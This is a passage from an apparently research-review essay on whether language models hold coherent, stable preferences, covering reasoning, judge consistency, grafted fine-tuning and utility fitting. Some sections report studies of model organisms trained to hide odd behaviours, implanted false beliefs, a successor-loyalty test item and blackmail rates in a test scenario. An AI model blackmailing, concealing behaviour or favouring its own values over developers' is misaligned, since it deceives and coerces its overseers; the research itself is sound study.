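In a more informative experiment, Tak and colleagues offered models a sure sum or a gamble, with expected values up to 15% apart. Without reasoning, the probability of gambling often hardly changed as the gamble improved. With reasoning, it rose steeply around the point where the two expected values were equal. The models hadn't been given a goal, so they had adopted the rule of maximising expected value themselves. This could reflect a preference for money, or a habit learned from textbook problems that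 look just like this one.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites this work as evidence that design choices can improve a model's rationality, and proposes using tests of this kind to train models. But he also notes that Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies between models' forecasts of logically related events, even in models that used extended reasoning. For example, a model may estimate the probability that an event will happen in one conversation, and the probability that it won't in another. Each estimate can follow from a sensible argument, yet the two may not add up to 1.

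### One rule or a new rationale each time

Written reasoning can make answers consistent by giving the model a rule to apply. Suppose the rule is to compare the horse, the kayak and the $10 by resale price. If the model applies it correctly, its answers can't form a cycle, and the position of the options should matter less, because swapping them doesn't change their prices.

The benefit depends on using the same rule for every question. For example, a model might compare the resale prices of the items in 80% of its answers, which gives the order horse, kayak, $10. In the other 20%, it compares how easy they are to store, which reverses the order. If it picks a rule independently for each of the three pairwise questions, its answers will form a cycle 16% of the time, but they never will if it uses one rule for all three.

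Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a study of language models that judge other models' answers. They gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions and had them compare every pair in both orders. They suspected that judges changed their criteria from one pair to the next, which they call situational preference. To prevent this, they had the judge write its criteria once for each question and use them for all 15 pairs. With fixed criteria, the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order fell by 16.1%, and their measure of global inconsistency, the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking, fell by 11.0%.

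The measure of global inconsistency captures more than cycles. It counts the verdicts from both orders of each pair, so every pair on which the judge disagrees with itself requires changing at least one verdict. On the harder set of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with itself on 25% of the pairs, or 3.75 out of 15. Its total was 4.08 changes, which leaves at most about 0.33 for conflicts between different pairs. Most of the judges' inconsistency was therefore sensitivity to order, and a fixed set of criteria seems mainly to reduce that.

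Feng and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its consistency improved from low to high, but they describe the benefit of deeper reasoning as minor. This suggests that keeping the criteria fixed helps more than thinking longer about each pair, although the evidence on depth comes from one model.

Separate chains of reasoning can also make answers less consistent. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a response met each of several requirements, such as containing exactly two sentences, by answering yes, partial or no. They ran four models with reasoning off and on, and measured how often the labels changed across five sampled runs at temperature 1, after harmless changes to the prompt, and after harmless changes to the response.

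| Model | Labels that changed across repeated runs, off → on | After changes to the prompt, off → on | After changes to the response, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.5% → 14.7% | 9.0% → 8.6% | 7.5% → 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% → 5.2% | 6.4% → 6.2% | 5.0% → 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% → 14.1% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.5% → 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7.4% → 14.8% | 5.6% → 6.7% | 3.8% → 7.4% |

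Reasoning made three of the four models less consistent across repeated runs, and it made Haiku almost five times as likely to change a label. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 was less consistent across repeated runs but slightly more consistent when the question was reworded, so whether reasoning appears to help it depends on which test is used.

Random sampling explains part of this pattern. At temperature 1, a model makes very few random draws when it gives a label directly but hundreds when it reasons first, and an early word can determine which argument it pursues. The tests with changed wording used temperature 0, which removes most of this variation.

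A judge can become less consistent without judging worse. About 85% of the correct labels were "yes", so a judge that always said yes would be perfectly consistent and about as accurate as the best models in the study. Reasoning improved all four models' macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to each of the three labels. Some of the added inconsistency may come from a judge that has started looking for faults and flags a borderline one on some runs but not others. The results show that reasoning can reduce stability, but they concern verdicts on requirements, so the size of the effect may not carry over to preferences between outcomes, such as a choice between a horse and a kayak.

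Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, to choose between receiving $20 and $30. In the transcript, the model alternates several times between reasoning that $30 is more money, so it should probably pick that, and reasoning that an AI has no preferences and can't receive money, so it should answer "Indifferent". It concludes that it should answer "Indifferent", but then answers $30. When the researchers altered its activations to make it angrier, it treated $30 as the obvious answer. Either argument would give consistent answers if the model used it every time. A model that alternates between them, and whose answer can contradict its own written conclusion, could choose differently on repeated runs even when the choice looks trivial.

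### Exposing an ordering or constructing one

Reasoning might make a model's preferences more coherent by revealing an ordering that the model already has but doesn't express in a direct answer. Or the model might form an ordering only as it writes. Ajayi and colleagues argue for the first explanation. They found that reasoning helped least in the categories where models were least coherent, whereas they would expect it to help most there if models formed the ordering as they wrote.

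This argument rests on little data. Religion, one of the two weakest categories, has only one ladder, which gives 30 curves per model, so GPT-5.4's rise there from 7% to 10% means three curves passed instead of two. Personal freedom, the other weak category, has three ladders, and life and species, the strongest, has four. With so few ladders, a badly written one could lower a whole category's score under either hypothesis. The category averages also cover nine models with reasoning off but only seven with it on, and not all the models are the same.

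Comparing models instead of categories gives the opposite result. Of the six models, Nano scored lowest without reasoning and gained the most from it. By Ajayi and colleagues' criterion, this favours construction. They explain the gain as reasoning making up for limited capacity, but then they count this kind of evidence for exposure when comparing categories and don't count it against exposure when comparing models.

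The pattern across models is also not strong evidence for construction. The correlation between a model's score without reasoning and its gain from reasoning is −0.94, but the gain is the score with reasoning minus the score without it. Because scores without reasoning vary much more than scores with it, the correlation would be about −0.92 even if the two scores were unrelated.

The criterion is doubtful because construction and exposure are each compatible with both patterns. To construct an ordering, a model needs a rule that it can find again on the next question. This should be easy for "save more species" and difficult for a disputed matter such as religion, so construction could easily fail where coherence is lowest. Exposure could also help the weakest model most, if that model has an ordering but can't use it when answering in a single token.

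The experiments with emotions give construction some support. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, and with reasoning on it almost stopped gambling, even when the gamble had the higher expected value. Its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly, so the model could follow a quite different ordering fairly consistently when given a reason in the prompt. They report that for many tasks, steering with emotions was largely cosmetic without reasoning. But a model that can act afraid may still have an ordering of its own when it isn't asked to act.

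Comparing the content of the answers would be a better test than comparing the size of the gains. The tester reads the answer-token probabilities with reasoning off, averages the log-odds over both orders of the options, and checks whether these small preferences predict the choices made with reasoning on. Suppose the direct answer favours the horse at 0.55. If reasoning exposes an existing preference, it should usually push that probability up towards 1. If reasoning constructs the preference, the probability could just as well drop to 0.1. The tester then compares the rank correlation between the on and off orderings with a baseline, such as the correlation between two separate runs with reasoning on. If the separate runs correlate at 0.95 and the on and off orderings at 0.90, reasoning has mostly made an existing ordering firmer. A correlation of 0.40 between on and off would mean that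 reasoning had changed the content substantially.

A low correlation still wouldn't prove construction, because the direct answers might be a poor guide to what the model has stored. For a closer look, the tester can interrupt the reasoning at several points, such as before it starts, a quarter of the way through and halfway through, then add "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the two letters. If reasoning exposes a stored preference, the final choice should be ahead at the start or soon after, and its probability should rise steadily. If reasoning constructs the preference, the early probabilities should barely help predict the final choice, which should emerge when the model states a rule.

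The tester can also change which rule the model reasons from. In one condition, the model reasons about the horse and the kayak starting from a passage about resale price that it wrote earlier. In the other, it starts from an equally fluent passage about storage. If the whole ordering changes to match the passage, the written rule is enough to determine it. That wouldn't explain why the model normally chooses one rule over another, so the tester should also record which rules it writes unprompted across many runs. A model that nearly always arrives at resale price has something stable in its weights, though this may be a way of comparing things rather than a ranking of them.

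## Changing the training to see what moves the preferences

Comparing two finished checkpoints shows only the combined effect of all the training between them. A researcher who controls the training can change one stage, keep the others fixed and measure the preferences again. If the preferences shift more than they do between runs that differ only in random seed, the change in training caused the shift.

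Such a result is still weaker evidence about a preference's origin than it seems. Suppose that extra training on legal contracts makes a model choose between a horse and a kayak almost at random. That training could have damaged something learned in pre-training, something learned in post-training, or only the model's habit of answering with a letter.

A more informative experiment would take two base models and two sets of tuning data, and tune each model on each set. If models with the same base ranked horses, kayaks and $10 alike whatever their tuning data, the ranking would come from pre-training. If models with the same tuning data agreed instead, it would come from post-training. The experiments below vary only one stage at a time, and most measure either how firm the preferences are or what they favour, but not both.

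### Training on documents before or after post-training

Nutter, Roytburg and their co-authors varied when a model learned something new. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of machine-written texts about an invented state of affairs until it behaves as if the texts were true. One set has about 40,000 documents, such as company letters and news articles, describing an AI system with a strong concern for animal welfare. Three more sets describe other odd behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion.

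Researchers usually apply this training to a finished assistant, which Nutter and colleagues call native training. Their alternative is grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its weights change, and add the same changes to the tuned model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ = θ_base + Δ + (θ_post − θ_base)

Here θ_base and θ_post are the weights before and after post-training, and Δ is the change that the base model learned from the documents. The right-hand side shows that the grafted model is the base model plus the effect of the documents plus the effect of the original post-training. The document training never runs on the tuned weights, so it can't adjust itself to them or undo them. (Real mid-training would run post-training after the documents, and post-training might then respond to what the documents had changed. The formula leaves this out.)

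The team measured each model's preferences with 12,500 pairwise comparisons among 500 concepts, putting the options in random order and reading the probabilities of the answer tokens. They then fitted a Thurstone model with the same noise for every item and computed fitted decisiveness over all pairs, which the table gives on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and training | Untouched | Native training | Graft | Share of the loss that grafting avoided |
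|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, four behaviours | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four behaviours | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, animal welfare | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 | 61% |
| Qwen3-14B, five false facts | 65.3 | 30.6 | 60.1 | 85% |

A score of 65.3 means the favoured item in an average pair wins with probability 0.83. Native training on the four behaviours lowered this probability to 0.67 for Qwen, and grafting lowered it to 0.72. The false facts in the last row include the claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, comes from a single training run, so its gap of 6.6 points could be partly due to chance.

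### Whether grafting just has a weaker effect

Grafting might preserve a model's preferences simply because it changes the model less. The team scored how clearly each model showed the behaviour the training was meant to teach. On Llama, the untouched model scored 27.2, the natively trained one 74.6 and the grafted one 42.5. Grafting produced about a third of native training's change in behaviour and about a quarter of its loss in decisiveness. On Qwen, it produced 80% of the change and 65% of the loss. Relative to how much the models learned, grafting's advantage is much smaller than it appears in the table.

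In a later stage of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to hide their odd behaviour, using chat transcripts that also contained examples of it. This narrowed the gap in behaviour, leaving the grafted Llama models only 2.1 points behind the native ones. The grafted models' lead in fitted decisiveness also shrank, from 31.6 points to 11.9. Weaker learning of the behaviour probably explains a good part of the original lead, but not all of it.

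The false facts allow a cleaner comparison. The team saved the natively trained model after every eighth of its training and picked the earliest version that believed the false facts as much as the grafted model did, judging by answers to open-ended questions. That version came about a quarter to three eighths of the way through training. On the full set of questions, its belief score was 84.2 and the grafted model's was 81.8, but its fitted decisiveness was only 33.1, compared with 60.1 for the grafted model. For this kind of training, then, grafting does protect the preferences. Native training had also done most of its damage by that point, since the rest of the training lowered decisiveness only from 33.1 to 30.6.

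The results for Olmo 3 look even better for grafting, but they are harder to trust because the graft barely changed the model's beliefs. An update with so little effect on beliefs could easily leave preferences unchanged too. On the final Instruct version of the 32-billion-parameter model, fitted decisiveness was 63.4 with the graft and 61.3 without it. Updates trained after instruction tuning, after preference optimisation or on the final checkpoint reduced it to between 31.9 and 44.2. But when the models wrote freely about the fictional AI system from the documents, a judge found that the natively trained model treated it as real 90% of the time and the grafted model never did.

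### What the damage says about origins

Nutter and colleagues hypothesize that native training interferes with the post-training that gave the model its coherence. The experiments support the idea that native training interferes with post-training, but not that the model's coherence began in post-training.

In Olmo 3, an update trained right after instruction tuning did roughly as much damage as one trained on the final checkpoint, while an update trained before instruction tuning did none. Whatever native training disturbs therefore seems to exist by the end of instruction tuning.

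But instruction tuning may have created an ordering that the base model lacked, or it may have taught the model to turn an existing ordering into a firm choice of A or B. In both cases, later training could break what instruction tuning had built, and an update trained before instruction tuning could leave it intact. The damage shows that coherence is fragile, but it could be fragile whichever stage it came from.

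Measuring the base model's preferences would help separate these cases. Nutter and colleagues trained an update on the mid-trained base of Olmo 3, but the earliest checkpoint they tested for preferences came after instruction tuning.

Fitted decisiveness itself is another difficulty, because it falls when a model becomes more sensitive to the order of the options. The paper's appendix shows how large this effect can be. For a version of Nemotron Super, a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the raw preference score was 98.2, which apparently means that single answers were almost certain. Its order consistency, however, was 69.8%, and its fitted decisiveness was only about 62. If a model answers with near certainty but changes its choice on 30% of pairs when the options swap places, averaging over the two orders already brings its decisiveness down to about 69. Position would then account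 for most of the shortfall from 100. (The estimate is rough, because the raw score covers only the pairs that the model compared, whereas the fitted score covers all of them.)

If fitted decisiveness falls after extra training, the model may have lost its preferences, or it may still have them but with the position of the options overriding them more often.

### Other kinds of extra training

The use of fitted decisiveness as a sign of damage comes from Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026. A model organism is a model that researchers have given a flaw, such as a secret loyalty, to study it. Arcadia tested three collections of them: models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving one; models with hidden behaviours; and models that had become generally harmful after training on narrowly harmful data.

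Among ordinary models of the same family, fitted decisiveness rose with capability. In almost every model organism, it fell well below the original model's level, even where scores on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed. The note says that the organisms lost coherence compared with their "base model", but that term refers to the tuned assistant the researchers started from, not a model fresh from pre-training, so the comparison doesn't measure what post-training adds.

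The drop in the character models matters most here because they had trained on conversations, which makes it unlikely that damage occurs only when a chat model trains on ordinary documents. The false-facts experiment supports this, since a quarter of its training examples were instruction-following exchanges and the natively trained model still lost more than half of its decisiveness.

These results also count against a simple version of the post-training hypothesis, in which any further tuning makes a model more coherent. Arcadia Alignment suspects that models have mostly coherent preferences up to the end of instruction tuning and that some later training degrades them. The team presents this as an impression to investigate, based on two to three weeks of exploratory work.

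Readers of the note disputed how damaged the models were. One thought that decisiveness might point to something real but found the rest of the evidence weak, because nobody should expect a model trained to speak in poetry to follow instructions precisely. A developer of the models with hidden behaviours said the Qwen versions had been trained on a new chat format without reasoning, which could explain their broken reasoning. Nutter and colleagues reused Arcadia Alignment's code and list of 500 concepts for the grafting study, so that study is not an independent check on the measure.

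### The same base model with different post-training

Two further results in the grafting study bear more directly on what post-training contributes, although the team collected them for another purpose.

The researchers had to post-train a model themselves to compare grafting with real mid-training. They started from Qwen3-14B-Base, trained it briefly on educational web pages as a control, and then tuned it on 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. The resulting assistant had a fitted decisiveness of 17.6, compared with 65.3 for the official Qwen3-14B assistant, which comes from the same base model. In an average pair, the favoured item wins with probability 0.59 in the researchers' assistant and 0.83 in the official one.

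This difference is about 48 points, more than any loss from native training in the earlier table. Nearly all of it must come from post-training, because the web pages amounted to only 27 million tokens. Pre-training followed by a modest round of instruction tuning was evidently not enough to produce firm choices on this test.

The base model may still have had an ordering. Some of the home-made assistant's indecision may come from trouble with the format, since it was generally poor at answering questions. It scored 19.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. It met 45% of the requirements on the instruction-following test IFEval, while the official assistant met more than 80%. However, it scored 75% on MMLU, so it could answer some multiple-choice questions. A close match between the two assistants' orderings would suggest that the heavier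 post-training mainly made the preferences firmer.

Olmo 3 gives a second comparison, between Instruct and Think versions that start from the same mid-trained base model. Nutter and colleagues found a fitted decisiveness of 61.3 for the final Instruct checkpoint and 33.2 for the final Think checkpoint. Different post-training again led to very different scores, but this time the version trained to reason scored lower.

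The test's format may explain that as well. It reads the probabilities of the answer tokens immediately, but the Think version has learned to reason first. When asked whether things such as penicillin and Mount Everest were real or fictional, the Think version gave "real" an average probability of only 77%, compared with 94% for the Instruct version. The Think version surely learned these facts, but the team suspects that Olmo's chat format and its use of thinking tokens lowered the probability. The same problem could lower its preference scores.

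The study also tested the Think branch after instruction tuning, after preference optimisation and at two points during reinforcement learning. These checkpoints all answered without written reasoning, so comparing them can show how reasoning training changes a model's direct answers. The paper plots their scores on a chart but gives exact values only for the final checkpoint. Because the Think version had trouble with easy factual questions, a drop in scores would not necessarily mean that reasoning training had weakened the model's preferences.

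### Changing the text a model learns from

The experiments so far concern how firm preferences are. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied their content by changing the pre-training text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what their training data contained about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

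The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the model's own values. The questions came from articles and textbooks on AI safety, and the team wrote synthetic documents only for situations in the article questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

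| Pre-training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers avoided much of the usual difficulty of questioning base models by including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the mid-training data. They also presented each question with the options in both orders, so a rate as low as 9% means that position bias had little effect. At that rate, the last model in the table must have chosen the aligned action in both orders in at least 82% of cases. Training before any assistant tuning can therefore produce choices that are firm and consistent in direction.

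This isn't evidence of a coherent ordering, because each action appears in only one question and so no three actions can form a cycle. The model also needed only one rule, to pick whatever a well-behaved AI would do, and it was trained on millions of documents that illustrated that rule. Ordinary web text contains no comparable agreement about whether a horse is better than a kayak.

The team then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Since the post-training was identical, the 25-point gap must come from the earlier training data.

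Some of the differences between the models did not persist through post-training. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI was the most misaligned of the four before post-training, but afterwards it was less misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, so the ranking of the base models did not predict the ranking of the tuned ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

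In the Nemotron experiment, the effect of earlier training faded but did not disappear. Cho and colleagues mid-trained one version of the model on documents about a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI, and made a control version without them. They found that before instruction tuning, the version trained on the documents never resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, while the control did so 19% of the time. Nutter and colleagues tested later checkpoints of both. After instruction tuning, the constitutional version blackmailed 31.5% of the time and the control 37%. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%. With 400 samples per model, the gap after instruction tuning is small enough to be chance, but the gap after reinforcement learning is not.

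These findings need not conflict with *Value Drifts*, in which instruction tuning largely set a model's stances. Tuning may determine stances on the topics its data covers, while pre-training determines the rest. Tice and colleagues' data fits this idea. Their post-training safety examples dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, while their test questions dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. They attribute to this mismatch a slight rise in misaligned choices after they tuned the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI.

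On this account, a model's preference ordering could have several sources. Tuning might determine how it ranks honesty against flattery, because labellers often judge responses that involve both. Its preference for a horse over a kayak might instead come from web text that later training never contradicted. Researchers who compare the base and tuned models' orderings should therefore report the correlation separately for subjects that the tuning data covers and subjects that it doesn't.

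### Training for consistency directly

If post-training can create coherence, researchers should be able to create it deliberately. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Aligning with Logic* with Llama 3 8B Instruct, using people's judgements about which of two summaries was better.

Their method, REPAIR, removes contradictions from the training data before tuning. It gives each item a win-loss rate, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it appears in. Suppose annotators preferred a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10, $10 to a horse, a horse to a bicycle and a bicycle to $10. The horse's rate is 1/3, the kayak's and the bicycle's are 0, and the $10's is −1/3. REPAIR ranks the items by these rates and writes a new set of comparisons that follows the ranking. The new set puts the horse above the $10, reversing the annotators' choice, and doesn't compare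 the kayak with the bicycle because they are tied.

The original comparisons contained few contradictions, so the researchers reversed 10% of them at random. They tuned one model on this noisy data, another on the repaired data, and a third on the repaired data plus negated questions, such as which summary was worse.

| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Same choice after swapping the options | Consistent answer to the negated question |
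|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired comparisons with negations | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Transitivity here is the share of sets of five summaries for which the model's choices contain no cycle. Random choices would avoid a cycle about 12% of the time. Tuning on the repaired data raised transitivity by 14.3 points, but tuning on the noisy data raised it by 10.8, so most of the improvement did not require the repair. The repaired set was also about twice as large as the noisy one, so the extra examples might explain part of the remaining 3.5 points.

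The noisy data had a transitivity of 87.6%, so the model's choices contained fewer cycles than the data it learned from. The two figures describe different summaries and are not strictly comparable, but there is good reason to expect this result. A model can't easily memorise thousands of unrelated judgements, so it is easier for it to reduce its errors by learning what good summaries have in common. Once it scores every summary by the same criterion, many of the contradictions disappear. Preference optimisation could make models more coherent in the same way, even though the labellers contradict themselves and each other.

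Such training might produce coherence only in the kind of judgement it covers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on repaired comparisons did not make the model more consistent on negated questions, such as which summary is worse. It answered those consistently only after it had trained on them. Learning to compare summaries therefore seems unlikely to make a model rank horses and kayaks more consistently.

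A simple test would be to measure how coherent a model's choices among unrelated outcomes are before and after tuning it on summaries. If those choices became more coherent, the model would have learned something general about making comparisons. If only the summaries improved, the tuning would have taught the model how to judge summaries, and something else would have to explain the coherence of its other preferences.

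## Judging whether a fitted ordering amounts to stable values

A fitted utility function describes how a model answered one set of questions, asked in one way. If the ordering reflects stable values, the horse should still rank above the kayak when the tester rewords the question, asks it in the middle of a programming session, or asks it while the model is playing another character. The ordering should also extend sensibly to items that were not on the list. And the model should also choose the horse when the choice has consequences, for example when it is spending a user's money.

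### When a good fit is evidence

Some good fits are no evidence of stable values. Ajayi and colleagues cite the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's argument that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices. Strictly, no utility function fits a cycle, such as preferring a horse to a kayak, a kayak to $10 and $10 to a horse, but we can always remove the cycle by describing the options more finely. If "a horse instead of a kayak" and "a horse instead of $10" count as different options, they can have different utilities.

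Too few comparisons also guarantee a fit. Suppose a tester makes 499 comparisons among 500 outcomes by comparing each outcome after the first with a single earlier one. The answers cannot form a cycle, so some ranking would match all of them even if they were decided by coin flips.

A good test of a fit is whether it predicts choices that were not used to make it, and both of these fits would fail. If no option appears in more than one comparison, utilities fitted to some pairs can't predict choices on the rest. The coin-flipper's ranking predicts new pairs no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 7% of GPT-4o's pairs, and these predicted its choices on new pairs with 92% accuracy, so they do more than redescribe the data.

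However, the new pairs were made up of outcomes that had already appeared in about 36 comparisons each, on average. This makes the pairs much easier to predict, just as a football match is much easier to predict once each team has played 36 others. To predict where an unfamiliar outcome ranks, a tester has to know what makes outcomes rank high or low. The ladders of improved options test one such factor at a time, while the probes on Gemma's activations, which predicted preferences on a topic left out of their training, test many at once.

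### Rewording, context and character

The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained stable under translation and rewording, and also in a new context. Mazeika and colleagues placed the questions after software-engineering logs containing code and bug reports, which they revealed in ten stages. The utilities of seven sampled outcomes barely changed. This is decent evidence of stability, though it comes from two tuned models by one developer.

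A high correlation between two sets of utilities still leaves room for many changed preferences. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed and correlate at r, the share of pairs that both sets rank the same way is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.9 therefore means that about 14% of pairwise preferences have reversed. Most reversals will be between items of similar value, such as a horse and a kayak, while both will still rank above an asteroid strike. A tester should report the share of reversed pairs beside the correlation, and compare it with the share that reverses between two runs of the same prompt.

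Telling a model to play a character changes its fitted ordering far more than changing the wording does. Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts with a sentence such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, which by the same formula means agreement on 94% of pairs. Those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13, or agreement on 54%, close to the 50% expected of unrelated orderings.

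This doesn't show that the model lacks an ordering of its own, since the preferences it expresses when playing a character may differ from its own. A more informative test would use contexts that evoke another character without asking for one, such as a long quarrel with a user or a half-written crime novel. The coding logs are a mild test of this kind, because programming is an ordinary setting for an assistant.

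The answer format can matter too. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 12 tasks differently depending on whether they could reply freely or had to pick one of two tasks in a structured format. Each model placed the same tasks above and below "do nothing" in both formats, but the distances between tasks sometimes changed substantially. This was partly because both models, when replying freely, often declined to choose between two harmful tasks, which left little data for ranking them. Placing tasks consistently above or below "do nothing" was also fairly easy, because ten of the tasks came from the extremes of another model's ranking, such as writing a poem and designing a deadly virus.

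### The same preferences measured in dollars

A stricter test changes the type of question as well as its format. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked for the user's valuations in dollars. Because the preferences are the described user's, the results are only indirect evidence about a model's own choices.

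One type of question asked for the most the user would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the user became indifferent between it and another. If item x costs p, item y costs q, and U is what each is worth to the user in dollars, the second answer should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $500 for one hotel room and $620 for another, and that the rooms cost $400 and $450. By these estimates, the second room is the better deal by $170 − $100 = $70. If the model answers $20 when asked directly how much better the second deal is, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers.

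Ford and colleagues asked models 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, using nine user descriptions. For each description, they found the dollar values that best fit all the answers and tested whether the remaining error was larger than chance would produce. The error was larger than chance for all nine descriptions in five of the models, and for four descriptions in Qwen 3.6 27B. The typical error was 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19–45% for hotels.

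The order of the offers was more consistent across the two types of question than the distances between them were. Depending on the model, the two types gave significantly different amounts in 42–88% of comparisons, but clearly ranked the offers in opposite orders in only 2–13%. People's stated prices also shift with framing, and the study has no human baseline, so it is hard to judge whether the errors are large.

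Unstable distances are a problem for some of the best-known claims about models' values. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They derive such rates by fitting a curve, U = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

exp( (b₁ − b₂)/a )

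A gap of 2.3a between the curves gives a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 1.6a gives five to one. A modest narrowing of the gap would therefore halve the rate, even if the order of the countries stayed the same.

They also note that a model asked directly may deny valuing one country's people above another's, and they conclude that the pairwise choices reveal implicit values. The mismatch between the model's answer and its choices could equally mean that the ordering depends on how the tester asks. To decide between these readings, a tester would need a third measurement, such as how the model allocates aid when it runs a simulated relief budget.

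### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. They checked whether the reply matched the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it matched just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there were many options, but in more than a third of cases the models named something other than their supposed favourite.

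Naming a painting is only an answer. The experiment on Gemma's task choices came closer to testing action, because the model had to start the task it had chosen. A choice that arises during some other task would be closer still. For example, an agent planning a trip could find two hotels that suit the user equally well, one of which donates to an animal charity. If the agent's bookings followed its ranking of animal welfare, the ordering would predict some of its choices outside the test.

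### One ordering or several

An ordering can also be unstable when the prompt stays the same, because the model may answer from different rankings on different occasions. Chawla and colleagues argue that this is common. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which of two cities is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected many people's judgements. For each task, each model compared all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders.

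Their first step was to test whether any single ordering could explain the answers. If the noise has the same distribution for every item, a single ordering implies strong stochastic transitivity. They ranked the items by average win rate b, took every triple i, j, k in that order, and averaged the shortfall

max( max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0 )

where p_ij is the rate at which i beats j. Sampling error alone creates some shortfall. To estimate how much, they fitted win rates of the form g(b_i − b_j), where g is any curve that never falls, and simulated 1,000 data sets from the fit. The real shortfall was larger in nearly every case, and it remained so within each wording and order.

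This is good evidence against one ordering with equal noise, but not against one ordering with unequal noise. If the horse, the kayak and the $10 have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 9, the horse beats the kayak with probability 0.84 but the $10 with probability only 0.69. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though there is only one ordering. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't rule out their model.

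The labels may also bias the choices. The procedure as printed draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them through every wording and both orders. If a model favours the letter A, and the horse is labelled A against the kayak but Q against the $10, the horse gains in one pair and loses in the other. Chawla and colleagues count the random letters as a control for label bias, but randomising between pairs doesn't remove the bias within a pair, which could produce violations that survive their other controls.

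They then fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. For each question, the model draws ranking k with probability π_k and chooses item i over item j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk))

Here θ_ik is the score of item i in ranking k, and α_k is the chance that a choice is a coin flip, independent of the scores. The effective number of orderings is exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). It is 2 for two equally likely rankings and 1.4 for two rankings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. An asterisk in the table marks a fit that did not converge well.

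| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |

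The fits allowed at most five orderings, so 4.89 is close to the maximum. In tests on simulated data, the method was less reliable with five orderings than with four or fewer. The number also doesn't reflect how much the orderings differ, so two nearly identical orderings with equal weight still count as two.

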